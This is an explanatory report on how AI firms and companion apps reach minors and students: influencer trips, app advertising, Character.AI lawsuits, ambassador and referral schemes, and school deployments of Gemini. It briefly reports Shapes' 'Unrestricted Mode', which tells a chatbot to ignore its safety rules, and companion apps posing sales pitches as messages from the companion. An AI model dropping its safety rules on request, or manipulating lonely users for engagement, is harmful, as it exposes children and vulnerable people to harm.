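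OpenAI's best-known effort is a trip it hosted in summer 2026 at Wildflower Farms, a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley, where creators tried out and promoted its new ChatGPT tools for work. DesignRush calls the event "Summer Club" and compares it to the influencer retreats held by the fashion retailer Revolve and the skincare brand Rhode. According to SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*, the guests mostly covered technology and careers. They included Justyn Berkovits, who reviews AI tools and has 171,000 TikTok followers, and Grace McCarrick, who gives advice on human resources and has 146,000. OpenAI would not disclose how many people it invited or how many declined.

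Several guests made their connection to OpenAI clear. Megan Lieu told followers she was on "a two-day brand trip with none other than OpenAI", and Berkovits wrote that ChatGPT had flown him out. Marisa Chentakul's caption was vaguer, describing an "adult summer camp" with "oai", which a reader outside the industry might not recognise as OpenAI. A free trip counts as a material connection even if the creator receives no fee.

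The guests' audiences are probably mostly adult, since the product was for work and the guests usually talked about job interviews and office life. SAN gives their follower counts but not their followers' ages. None of these campaigns, large or small, has a published figure for viewers under 18, and only the platforms and the sponsors could produce one.

### Refusals and the backlash

Some creators turn these deals down. Shibu quotes one who said they could not support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Others criticised creators who accepted. Charlee Remitz, an influencer who had spent June campaigning without pay for limits on data centres, called going on the OpenAI trip immoral. Meredith Lynch, another creator, accused the guests of cashing "their Sam Altman checks" at the expense of communities near data centres.

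McCarrick defended attending the event, saying her morals were intact, she was excited about AI and she wanted to hear from the people in charge of such a large change. On LinkedIn she added that her critics all used smartphones and mostly wore clothes from factories with poor working conditions. She also complained that women were taking most of the criticism although more men had gone. Lieu was baffled by the reaction and said she was moving in the direction of change. Chentakul deleted her post. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed debate and valued creators who were willing to attend its events and "ask tough questions".

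The backlash to OpenAI's influencer trip may have looked bigger than it was. Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* reports that CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, classed 59% of online conversation about the trip as positive and 26% as negative, though the positive share may include the guests' own posts. Critics complained about the environment, jobs and trust, but not about the protection of minors.

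Even so, the criticism shows that established influencers face a pressure that UGC campaigns avoid. Carmen Vicente, a creator quoted by SAN, argues that growth brings influencers bigger offers but erodes the trust that made them worth hiring. Established creators can lose followers by accepting a bad deal, and some will refuse for that reason. A student with a three-week-old account has few or no followers to lose. If the videos draw complaints, the company can have the student switch to a new account, and viewers who never learn that the videos were advertisements won't complain about the sponsorship.

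## How do companion apps find young users?

Companion apps reach young people by advertising on social platforms, paying creators and users to post, promoting themselves in Reddit and Discord communities, offering familiar fictional characters, and appearing in app stores with ratings suitable for teenagers. Most of this costs little, and some developers work alone. Journalists, researchers and campaigners have documented each of these routes but have not measured how many minors saw the promotion.

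### Advertisements and the platforms' rules

Linky AI, a companion app with more than 10 million downloads on Google Play, advertises heavily on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Indicator reports that the advertisements invite users to build a digital girlfriend who looks like "a friend, colleague, or ex". Sensor Tower, a data firm, estimates that the app's developers took $700,000 in purchases in one month. Instagram admits users from age 13, so some minors may see the advertisements, although the mention of a colleague or an ex suggests an adult customer and both app stores rate Linky for people aged 17 and over.

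Shapes, a platform on which users design their own AI friends, also accepts users from 13. Most of the public evidence about its marketing comes from *Shapes, Inc*, by the campaign group Truth in Advertising. In Google advertisements, Shapes promised "unlimited freedom" to create virtual friends who will "never ghost" you. It also described its AI models as "all free", but more than half require virtual currency, and buying that currency turns on automatic top-ups until the user turns them off. When the group's testers signed up as a 15-year-old, they could choose an "Unrestricted Mode" that instructs the chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Truth in Advertising looks for faults in marketing, but anyone with an email address could check this finding by signing up. Shapes did not respond to the group.

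Meta and Google both have rules for dating advertisements that would keep companion apps away from minors if the rules covered those apps. Meta's *Dating Ads* policy requires written permission, limits the audience to adults and forbids advertisers to promote "connections with fictitious groups or individuals". Read literally, that bans any advertisement for an AI girlfriend as a dating service. But the policy doesn't mention AI companions, and Linky's advertisements suggest that Meta either doesn't apply it to them or doesn't enforce it. Meta also bans nudity and sexually suggestive content in general, but an advertisement for a fully dressed, affectionate chatbot would comply with that rule.

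Google began enforcing its rules on dating and companionship ads in March 2025. Google's *New Dating and Companionship Ads policy and advertiser certification program* (2024) requires advertisers to be certified and bans the promotion of underage dating. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Dating & Companionship Google Ads Policy & Certification* (2024), a dating service must also exclude users under 18. PPC Land's *Google reduces geographical restrictions for dating ads* adds that Google prohibits dating services that use chatbots without clearly disclosing them. Shapes could not meet the age condition. Presumably, Google either does not count a "virtual friend" as companionship or missed the advertisements.

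TikTok and Apple focus on sexual content. TikTok's *Ad Policy Handbook* bans advertising for adult sexual products and services worldwide. TikTok says in its *Youth Safety* policy that it does not use the data of users aged 13 to 17 to personalise advertisements, and it prohibits advertisements that may harm them. Apple's *Unacceptable or prohibited content guidelines* exclude text or images that refer to an adult subject, even implicitly. A romance app with no explicit content might satisfy both companies, although a strict reviewer could object that romance is an adult subject or that the app may harm a 14-year-old.

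Journalists have found thousands of ads for AI companions that got past Meta's screening. In 2024, Wired found more than 29,000 ads for "AI girlfriends" in Meta's public archive, about 2,700 of them still running, according to Fox Business' *Ads on Facebook, Instagram for explicit 'AI girlfriends' prompt Meta crackdown*. More than half were labeled "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). In 2025, Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* identified more than 2,000 that broke the rules. Meta removed the ads both times after journalists reported them.

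Wired counted every such advertisement in the archive, while Indicator counted only those it judged to break the rules, so the fall from 29,000 to 2,000 does not show that Meta's screening improved. The nearest test on TikTok concerned a different product. Business Insider's *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers* (2026) reported on an investigation by Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI content. There is no comparable count for Google or Apple. A better test of what minors see would be to open accounts for imaginary 13- and 16-year-olds on each platform and record which companion advertisements appear.

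### Paying people to post

Minh Luong, a developer in London, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he won the first 10,000 users of his companion platform, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026). He was running the platform alone, so he probably spent far less than the $200,000 that 10,000 users would have cost at a bounty of $20 a sign-up. The Bureau does not name the influencers or give their fees, so readers cannot check their audiences or whether they disclosed the payments.

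Luong does not know his users' ages either, since OpenCharacter collected no age data. He told the Bureau that they skewed "on the younger side" and that most of the chats he saw were romantic or sexual role-play. By June 2026, he had sold the platform to an undisclosed buyer, and it had about 100,000 users.

Truth in Advertising found that Shapes rewards users with "gems", a virtual currency, for posting about the platform on Tumblr, Reddit and X. Gems can buy access to the paid AI models, so a 13-year-old without a bank card can get a better chatbot by advertising Shapes. Shapes does not tell users to disclose the reward, as US rules require, and many of the sample posts on its site look spontaneous. Minors could be advertising to other minors this way, but the posters' ages are unknown.

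Other companies have begun advertising without human promoters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, found that marketers use synthetic images of crying women on TikTok to promote AI companions as well as apps for GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. These images cost less than the user-generated content campaigns that sell study apps, and no student has to appear on camera.

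### Characters that children already know

Fans of a game or television series can search a companion app for a favourite character and chat with a version of it. This brings in users without advertising, and other users often build the characters for free. By August 2025, Character.AI reportedly offered more than 100 million characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company and its two founders, alleges that these included characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, all programmes for young children. It also alleges that the company created new characters in response to demand, including some for brand and holiday marketing.

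In autumn 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters, alleging that some were sexually exploitative. Character.AI said it had removed them. Other apps use celebrities to attract young users. Shapes' popular chatbots include versions of Beyoncé, Nicki Minaj and Cristiano Ronaldo, and Indicator found imitations of at least a dozen well-known people on Linky.

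A chatbot of a cartoon puppy is some evidence that an app attracts children, but adults and older teenagers also enjoy childhood characters, often as a joke. The company could check by counting the declared ages of the people who talk to each character, but it would also need to know how many had lied about their age, which is harder.

After a person has signed up, companies can use the character to sell. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) tried 30 apps for *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* and found that EVA AI Girlfriend presented ads for its paid subscription as coming from the companion. Other apps sent notifications that looked like messages from a companion who wanted the user back. Noé Campo, who runs a small platform called Seewa AI, told the Bureau that his system emails people who have been silent for several days. He gave the example "I miss you, is your boss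 still annoying you?" A disclosure label on the original TikTok video would not address this later advertising, which relies on what the user has confided.

### Store listings rated for teenagers

Google Play rates many companion apps "Teen", meaning suitable from age 13. Among the apps that Brigham and colleagues sampled, the five with the most reviews were Grok (which has a companion mode), Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Google Play rated all five "Teen", while Apple's App Store rated Grok 12+ and the other four 17+. A parent who blocks everything above "Teen" on an Android phone would therefore let Character.AI through, but a similar limit on an iPhone would block it.

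Apps rated for adults don't always check users' ages. Of the 24 sampled apps with an adult rating in at least one store, five never asked for the user's age. Others accepted a typed birth date or a statement that the user was over 18.

DeepSee's larger study of 4,346 companion apps found still lower age ratings. PPC Land's *DeepSee buyers lose age ratings* reports that Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI, which had a million downloads, was rated "Everyone", as was Dokichat, which sells "romantic AI chats". But Brigham and colleagues recorded Dokichat's Google rating as "Mature", so either the rating changed or the two teams looked at different listings. Developers supply the answers that ratings are based on, so a developer who wants young users has a reason to describe the app mildly.

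Teenagers browsing an app store also see the sales text for companion apps. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, quotes the listing for Lovey Dovey, which promises "heartfelt advice and exciting romantic chats". Claypool calls the app the most lucrative AI companion product of 2025 and says it is aimed at women, yet Google Play rated it for teenagers. Public Citizen wants tighter rules for these products, but the rating and the sales text were both public. They show that Lovey Dovey was open to teenagers, but not that its maker sought them out.

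The family-safety company Aura, whose figures DeepSee cites, found that sexual or romantic role-play made up 36.4% of children's interactions with companions, and homework help 13.1%. Aura sells protection to worried parents, and its customers' children may not be typical, but the figures suggest that a Teen rating doesn't fit many of these apps.

### Character.AI's marketing and the lawsuits

Character.AI marketed itself as entertainment and companionship. Its slogan before the first wrongful-death lawsuit was "AI that feels alive", and one advertisement showed several characters as real people working in an office, according to Claypool. The company's website offered a way to "connect, learn, and tell stories", and a help page told users that characters were "good at pretending to be real". In January 2023 its co-founder Noam Shazeer said the product would be "super super helpful to people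 who are lonely or depressed". None of these public statements mentions children, but they appeal to loneliness, which a recruiter of young users can easily exploit.

PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* states that Character.AI marketed itself to children under 13 until July 2024, while app stores rated it 12+. The rating alone does not show that the company marketed to those children, which would require evidence such as an advertisement or a targeting instruction.

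Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed on 8 January 2026, accuses the company of marketing an unsafe product to children and misleading parents about its safety. The state alleges that until late 2025 Character.AI accepted whatever birth date a user typed. It also alleges that the company tracked its users by age group, including declared minors and children under 13, and so knew that children were using its product. Character.AI has said that it has "always prioritized safety for all users".

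Two of the family lawsuits concern children who died by suicide. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14, and Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, was 13. Their parents allege that the chatbots drew both children into sexual conversations and deepened their isolation. Sewell was attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* and Juliana to one from the video game *Omori*. Kentucky's summary of the two cases describes the chats but not how either child first heard of the app, so the cases provide important evidence of the product's danger but little about its advertising.

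On the day Garcia sued Character.AI, in October 2024, the company described new safety measures such as a notice after an hour of use. That December it limited minors to characters that its staff had reviewed. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and the ban took effect in late November. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes were romantic or violent, and that children could get round the ban with a false birth date. Researchers for *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age after the company had announced its changes. Brigham and colleagues report that Character.AI later began to require users to verify their age through an outside company before they could chat.

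In January 2026 the company reached a settlement in principle with the families, whose case is separate from Kentucky's. The settlement leaves the families' allegations untested in court, including the claim that the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

### Where its teenagers went

After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers responded. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to four developers for its June 2026 investigation. Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote Seewa AI, and he also uses Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said HereHaven's core users were "16 to 25, give or take".

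That range is an estimate by someone with a commercial interest, and it could be wrong at either end. A developer might not know about 14-year-olds who lied about their age, or might not want to mention them. Still, makers of companion apps rarely say openly that minors are among their core users.

These developers were recruiting from a group that was bound to include many minors, since the ban applied only to under-18s. Adults were leaving too, some perhaps because they disliked age checks or content filters. A post that promises fewer restrictions to people who have just lost a favourite chatbot appeals to a loss that many 15-year-olds would find hard to bear. The lawsuits had also made the risks widely known, so recruiting minors this way was plausibly exploitative. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm on such platforms, although it does not say that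 HereHaven hosted them.

In the clearest case of known harm, Seewa AI told users their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them and see the photos people uploaded, about a third of which the site had tagged as "intimate". Campo admitted he needed to fix this. Seewa lists all its characters as over 18, but that does not protect a 15-year-old user.

Age checks on these platforms were usually weak, and often only required users to tick a box. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, had raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16 but said that stronger verification would drive users away. A developer who checks ages when competitors don't loses customers to them, which is an argument for a rule that covers all developers.

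Seewa had nearly 400 users but made only about $100 a month from subscriptions. These were priced at $12.49 or $24.99, so between four and eight people were paying. That is 1–2% of users, close to the 2.3% implied by Character.AI's figures. The developers did not need many paying users because they had spent so little to find them.

It is unclear how many teenagers moved. The Bureau quotes Luong saying that his users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities, but it gives no launch date for OpenCharacter, so some may have arrived before the ban. Its 100,000 users are also few compared with the 12 million a month that Character.AI still had in 2026. Most of the banned teenagers probably stopped, lied about their age or went to a larger rival. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that banning these sites one by one would not remove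 the demand. She is probably right, but a ban can still reduce the number of minors who come across one by accident.

### Who could count the minors

Published statistics on companion apps mostly do not count minors separately. Claypool cites Appfigures data in which 65% of users are aged 18 to 24, but the data exclude everyone under 18. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated that UK users visit companion sites 46 to 91 million times a month, but the estimate does not separate children from adults. Journalists used Meta's advertisement archive to count advertisements, but they did not report the ages of the people who saw them.

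Character.AI may have had the best records of where its young users came from. TechCrunch's *Texas attorney general accuses Meta, Character.AI of misleading kids* reported in 2025 that the company's privacy policy allowed it to track users across advertisements on TikTok, YouTube, Reddit, Facebook, Instagram and Discord, and to link the results to their accounts. The policy also covered teenagers. A spokesperson said the company was only beginning to explore targeted advertising on its own platform. If Character.AI also kept users' declared ages, as Kentucky alleges, it could work out how many self-declared minors had come from each platform's advertisements.

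The public copy of Kentucky's complaint redacts several passages that appear to give user numbers, along with the details of a Character.AI marketing email that a reporter asked the company about in January 2025. Character.AI, now bankrupt, has left its under-18 records out of its sale. If it deletes them before the states suing it obtain the totals, the best evidence of how it found those users could be lost.

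## What do student ambassadors do, and are any of them minors?

Student ambassadors run workshops, staff stalls and post on social media to get fellow students to use a company's AI product. The largest AI companies' ambassadors are university students, nearly all of them adults. A few smaller education companies also recruit high-school pupils, and most of these companies publish no age limit.

### The work and the pay

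Anthropic is paying $3,600 to each undergraduate who leads a Claude Builder Club in 2026–27. According to Anthropic's *Supporting student builders*, the leaders organise workshops, demo nights and hackathons, and share tips and free credits with members. Master's students and PhD researchers can earn the same sum by running discussion groups or science workshops. The previous year's role sounded more like marketing. In *Claude Student Ambassador*, the marketing agency Wasserman Next Gen offered students $1,750 for ten weeks at ten hours a week, or $17.50 an hour, to be "the face of Claude" on their campus.

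OpenAI calls its ambassadors Campus Leads. They work in pairs, hold four workshops and a showcase each semester, and host a weekly session in which students build projects with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Microsoft's *Be a Copilot Ambassador* describes ambassadors on more than 100 campuses who use events and posts to promote Copilot for "everything from study guides to meal plans". Google asks its US ambassadors to increase use of its AI tools in students' academic and personal lives. These ambassadors also report every week or month on event attendance, social media engagement and the growth of the student group they run.

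Perplexity's version is closest to a sales job. In spring 2026, Perplexity advertised for Comet Campus Activators to run all-day stalls in busy parts of campus. Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and the activators had to make sure visitors finished installing it and, where possible, made it their default browser.

| Company | Pay | Weekly time | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026–27 | $3,600 | No figure | Students aged 18 or over |
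| OpenAI, 2026–27 | Stipend each semester, no figure | 4–6 hours | Undergraduates aged 18 or over |
| Google, US, autumn 2026 | Hourly, perhaps $22–30 | Up to 15 hours | Full-time undergraduates |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Up to $1,500, plus possible bonuses | 3–5 hours | Full-time students at affiliated universities |
| Perplexity, spring 2026 | $500 an event, plus sign-up bonuses | At least 10 hours | US university students |

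The Google figure assumes that the full-time salary range in Google's advertisement, $46,000 to $61,500, applies pro rata. A Perplexity activator who held two events a month and worked the minimum hours would earn about $23 an hour before bonuses.

In several other countries, Google offers prizes and training instead of wages. Trinidade's *Google India Ambassador Program 2026* describes a 12-month scheme in which students collect points towards vouchers, jackets and Pixel phones, and must be willing to post about Gemini on their own social media. Google offers Egyptian and Saudi students mentoring, a certificate and merchandise for seven months of weekly "missions". VOI (2026) reports that Google chose about 2,000 ambassadors in Indonesia from 81,800 applicants, up from 800 ambassadors the year before. Google (2013) reports 136 ambassadors in that year's class for eight Asian countries.

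Google's job advertisement *Product Marketing Manager, Education and Student AI Adoption* describes a London post whose holder would move from seasonal recruitment to "daily habit formation" among UK students, partly through "an incentivized ambassador program". The manager would also have to increase subscriptions and daily users around exams and freshers' week. Ambassadors may sincerely want to teach their friends about AI, but their manager's job, as advertised, is to get those friends using Gemini every day.

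### Why a classmate is not an advertisement

Students expect a company to praise its own product, but they have less reason to doubt a friend whose advice has been good before. Google recruits with this in mind, preferring applicants with "an authentic network among peers" and expecting them to use their contacts in clubs, academic departments and campus media.

Unlike an advertisement, a Campus Lead can also see the same people every week from August to June and help them when something goes wrong. Meetings are often in clubs where people make friends, so a student who loses interest in the product may be reluctant to stop going. A member of the Claude club at the University of Pittsburgh told The Pitt News that much of the early meetings dealt with "Why is Claude so good", and that practical work came later.

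Students may not realise that a friend sharing a link in a class group chat is being paid, whereas a stall piled with Copilot merchandise is obviously marketing. The US rule on material connections applies in group chats too. One student's promotional page, *What is Comet*, offers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan and carries a disclaimer that an "independent Perplexity Campus Partner" operates it. Readers could easily take "independent" to mean unpaid, but Perplexity's campus partner programme offered money for sign-ups.

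Companies publish little evidence of how well their ambassador programmes work. Google says its Vietnamese programme, which has 600 ambassadors, has trained more than 32,000 students, or about 53 per ambassador. Some of those students must have used Gemini already, and others may never have opened it again, so the number is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Many college students in the United States already use AI, and some seek out training in it without a company paying their friends to recruit them. Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup and Lumina Foundation study in which 57% of college students used AI in their coursework every week. Marketing Brew's *On campuses, GenAI companies brand themselves as academic friends, not foes* reports that four AI workshops held by Duke University in summer 2025 drew 700 to 800 students. The university normally considers 20 to 30 a good turnout for a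 technology workshop.

The two Claude ambassadors at Pittsburgh found recruitment harder. They attracted interest at first by offering access to Claude Pro, which costs $20 a month, but struggled to recruit students outside computer science. Many computer science students already used Claude to code. Ambassadors may therefore do more to move existing users from one chatbot to another than to create new users.

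Google could measure the effect fairly easily, because its Indonesian programme grew from about 530 campuses to almost 2,000 in a year. It could compare the growth of Gemini use on the new campuses with growth at similar universities outside the programme. That would cover only university students, though, and the figures from Vietnam, Duke and Pittsburgh can't show whether a classmate's recommendation counts for more among school pupils.

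### The ages of the ambassadors

Anthropic and OpenAI require ambassadors to be at least 18. Google does too in India, and *Saatnya Mahasiswa Indonesia Unjuk Gigi! Google Buka Pendaftaran Student Ambassador 2025*, a notice from the Indonesian university Unesa, gives the same minimum for Indonesia. In the United States, the advertisements from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity ask for university enrolment but give no minimum age, so a 17-year-old first-year student could in principle apply, though there are unlikely to be many. Google's applicants, for example, had to be enrolled when applications closed in May, and most first-year students have turned 18 by then.

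Minors are more likely to be in the ambassadors' audience than to be ambassadors themselves. Several programmes require public posts, and school pupils who are choosing a university have reason to watch students' videos. Marketplace's *Some colleges are paying current students to post on social media* (2026) describes paid student influencers at Canisius University, in New York State, who help it appeal to a wider and younger audience. They promote a university, not an AI product, but a video about using Gemini to revise could reach the same 16-year-olds.

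Google may also have planned to recruit younger users in Britain. The London manager's duties included launching "dedicated acquisition streams for apprentices and further-education students". People in the UK can start an apprenticeship or a further-education course at 16. Google gave no ages and may have meant to limit the campaign to adults. Nothing in the advertisement suggests that Google wanted 16-year-olds as ambassadors.

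There seem to be few schemes that accept high-school pupils, and they come from smaller companies. Flint's *Student ambassador program* is the clearest example, because Flint sells an AI tool to schools. To become an ambassador, a pupil must pass a course on AI, create several learning activities with Flint and complete two "advocacy" tasks, such as presenting Flint to classmates or teachers, or writing at least 600 words for its blog. Numerade's *Social Ambassador* invites high-school and college students to make videos for the company's social media accounts and paid advertisements. Acely, which prepares pupils for the SAT and ACT university entrance tests, pays them to recruit friends. Knowunity's *Welcome! We’re so happy you’re here* invites users of its study app to earn rewards that might help with college applications, so the company presumably expects school pupils to apply.

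| Company | Reward | Minimum age | Parent's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Merchandise, certificate, chance of a scholarship | None given | None mentioned |
| Numerade | Monthly pay, possible bonuses | None given | None mentioned |
| Acely | $50 for each friend who signs up | 16 | Required under 18 |
| Knowunity | Volunteer hours, merchandise, letter of recommendation | None given | None mentioned |

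Only Flint presents its product as AI when it recruits ambassadors, so the other three are weaker evidence about AI marketing. The companies may ask for a date of birth or a parent's signature later. Other schemes like these probably exist, since a start-up needs only an online form to open one.

Acely has the strictest terms of the four, but applicants accept them by submitting the form, so a 16-year-old could apply without showing them to a parent, unless Acely checks before it pays. A pupil who signs up ten friends earns $500. Each friend gets $50 off, which makes the offer easier to accept and may hint that the recruiter gains something too. The scheme relies on friends' trust, but the likely cost to a friend is the price of a test-preparation course, so calling it exploitative would be an overstatement.

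Ambassador schemes for teenagers don't have to promote a product. Day of AI, an AI-literacy initiative, asks US high-school students to comment on its teaching materials and develop a project for their school or community. It requires a parent or guardian's permission and invites sceptics as well as enthusiasts. College Board, the organisation behind the SAT, has an ambassador programme unrelated to AI that accepts students from all four years of high school but nobody under 13. An AI company whose product is open to 13-year-olds could copy that age limit without looking unusual.

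### Referral bounties

Companies can also pay people who aren't ambassadors for referrals, using a personal link to track each recruiter's sign-ups. In autumn 2025, Perplexity offered college students up to $20, depending on the region, for each person they got to download its Comet browser, log in and submit one query.

Perplexity required recruiters to be in college, but its definition of a successful referral included no age condition for the new user. A 19-year-old could apparently earn as much for signing up a younger brother as for signing up a roommate. Perplexity warned that it would monitor the quality of referrals and said it wanted people who became "engaged Comet users", but a 16-year-old who used Comet for homework every night would meet that standard.

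Homework was a large part of the sales pitch. Perplexity told its student recruiters that Comet could help "get your assignments done faster", for example by drafting outlines and suggesting thesis statements. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that a developer had posted a clip of Comet finishing an online course assignment in seconds. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this," but a pupil who got the link from a friend might never have seen that warning.

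Perplexity also tested referral payments outside universities. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity prepares limited Invite and Earn program for Comet* describes cash payments to participating users who shared a personal link. According to a copy of its help page, Perplexity ended the Comet referral programme on 6 November 2025, but by the following spring it was offering sign-up bonuses to campus activators.

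SuprNotes, a study app, pays college students $2 for each person who signs up with a .edu email address, the kind that US universities issue, and then creates a first note. The email requirement excludes most minors from the sign-ups the company pays for, though a few have such an address, including 17-year-old first-years and some high-school pupils who take college courses.

The email rule matters more because SuprNotes pays bonuses. The company adds $500 when an ambassador reaches 200 sign-ups and another $500 at 400. An ambassador with exactly 400 sign-ups would earn $1,800, an average of $4.50 each, but the 400th alone would be worth $502. An ambassador at 390 therefore has a strong reason to sign up whoever is nearest, and without an age or email condition, that could be anyone with a phone.

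Referral rewards aren't always cash. OpenAI has offered people who refer others to Codex benefits such as a reset of their usage limit, and it caps the number of rewards in some offers. Under those terms, a recruiter gains little by signing up strangers.

### The defence and the criticism

Companies and ambassadors say the programmes teach students something useful. Greg Feingold, who oversees community programmes at Anthropic, told Marketing Brew that the students he meets already know that cutting corners with AI will harm their education. He said that addressing possible misuse is "a big part of our programming", and Anthropic has discussed the subject with faculty and students at the London School of Economics. But students who come to talk to Anthropic are probably more thoughtful about AI than most. Jacob Shelley, a health-law professor at Western University in Canada, told Fortune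 he was overwhelmingly convinced that his students had cheated on a final exam, many of them with AI.

Ambassadors get paid work, practice at running events and contact with possible employers. The testimonials on company websites are enthusiastic, but the companies chose them. Eden Brunner, one of the Pittsburgh ambassadors, defended the role more modestly, saying that the university had already arranged access to Claude for its students, and that she and her colleague were explaining how to use something that would otherwise cost at least $20 a month. This helps students who didn't know about it.

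How a company pays its ambassadors affects how far students can trust them to discuss misuse. Anthropic advertises a flat stipend, so a club leader should lose nothing by advising a friend against using Claude for an essay. A Comet activator a few sign-ups short of a bonus would lose money by giving the same advice.

Critics object to the influence that companies gain on campus, whatever individual ambassadors do. *OpenAI on campus* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that observers questioned the ethics of OpenAI's ambassador programme. Its headline described universities as having "little choice but to be complicit". Some of the strongest opposition comes from school pupils. On 20 October 2026, students from LaGuardia High School in New York rallied outside Lincoln Center to demand a freeze on AI. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) reports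 a related complaint that poorer schools are spending scarce money on AI while short of staff.

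## How do AI products enter schools?

AI companies reach pupils through schools by giving away accounts, paying for teacher training, making agreements with governments, and supplying lessons or exam practice. Free accounts and exam practice let pupils use a chatbot directly, at home as well as in class. Teacher training reaches pupils only if teachers introduce them to the tools they have learned to use. School contracts and privacy laws largely stop the companies from advertising to pupils or training AI on their work, but a pupil can still leave school accustomed to one company's product.

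| Route | US example | Scale | How the product reaches a pupil's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free accounts | Gemini in Miami-Dade, Florida | About 105,000 high-school pupils | The pupil logs in to the school account |
| Teacher training | National Academy for AI Instruction | $23 million to train 400,000 teachers | Only through a teacher's advice or homework |
| Government agreement | Gemini in Utah | Up to 680,000 pupils | As with free accounts, if the district accepts the offer |
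| Company-supplied material | SAT practice in Gemini, Miami-Dade | Every high-school pupil in the district | The pupil revises inside the chatbot |

### Free accounts in Miami

Miami-Dade County's school district, the third-largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT and similar chatbots in 2023. Two years later it began giving Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school pupils, most of them aged 14 to 18. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, called this the largest deployment by a US district at the time.

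The district's staff had spent months comparing nearly a dozen tools and posed as teenagers to try to provoke racist, violent or sexual replies. They chose Gemini partly because Google would not train its models on what pupils typed. Gemini also has extra limits on school accounts. When asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* in a demonstration for principals, it offered only to help structure one.

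Miami-Dade probably paid little or nothing for the chatbot itself. Google includes the Gemini app for free in every edition of Workspace for Education, its package of email, documents and classroom software for schools. In Miami it also provided an AI course for all 18,000 teachers, according to Google's *Partnering to power Miami’s AI-ready future*. Schools that want more can buy an add-on called AI Pro for Education.

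The plan included home use. Daniel Mateo, the assistant superintendent who designed the scheme, hoped that Gemini would help pupils who were stuck on a calculus problem late at night. At home, pupils still use the school version, with its limits, but without a teacher present.

Miami-Dade schools adopted Gemini before the district had detailed rules on AI. WLRN's *AI in schools* (2025) reported that pupils were using it in class by April 2025, and that in August the school board ordered district-wide guidelines to set out how much AI, if any, a pupil may use on an assignment.

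### From teenagers to all ages

Google opened its Gemini chatbot to teenagers with personal accounts in November 2023 and to those with school accounts in June 2024, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). A year later, it extended the school version to all ages, including children under 13, according to Google's *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025).

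Google Classroom, the app many teachers use to set and collect work, has a Gemini tab that Google previously offered only to students aged 18 and over. From 10 August 2026, Google turned the tab on by default for pupils of all ages in districts that already allowed them to use Gemini (Google, 2026). Pupils who hover over an assignment that is due soon may now see a "Learn with Gemini" option, which can turn class material into study guides and quizzes. This is useful, but it also puts the product in front of pupils when a deadline is making them anxious.

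Google announced in June that it would make its Gemini chatbot available to all students, and administrators can switch the Gemini tab off. But Michael Martin, the principal of an Ohio high school, learned of the change from a news story, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts had to decide almost at once, without the usual time to weigh a new tool.

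Google divides its school products into core services, such as Gmail, Classroom and Gemini, and additional services, such as YouTube. Core services have stricter privacy terms, but Google may turn new ones on automatically, without a decision by the school. Additional services are off by default in schools.

Other large companies are more restrictive in US schools. Jiang reports that Microsoft's Copilot is off by default and that an administrator can turn it on only for pupils aged 13 and over. OpenAI has a free version of ChatGPT for teachers, but pupils can't join it, and its teen version runs on personal accounts. Anthropic bars minors from Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers. These exclusions keep the products out of lessons, but a pupil who wants to use ChatGPT as their teacher does must open a personal account, which the school's contract does not cover.

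### Paying to train teachers

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large US teachers' union, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy has $23 million to give free training to more than 400,000 teachers, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile far-left account. OpenAI says $2 million of its share will come as engineering support, computing and technical guidance.

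The planned intake is about one in ten US teachers. If they teach one in ten US pupils, roughly five million, the companies are spending less than $5 per pupil. Perplexity paid more per head in referral bounties, but each bounty brought in a user, while many of these pupils may never hear which chatbot their teacher practised on.

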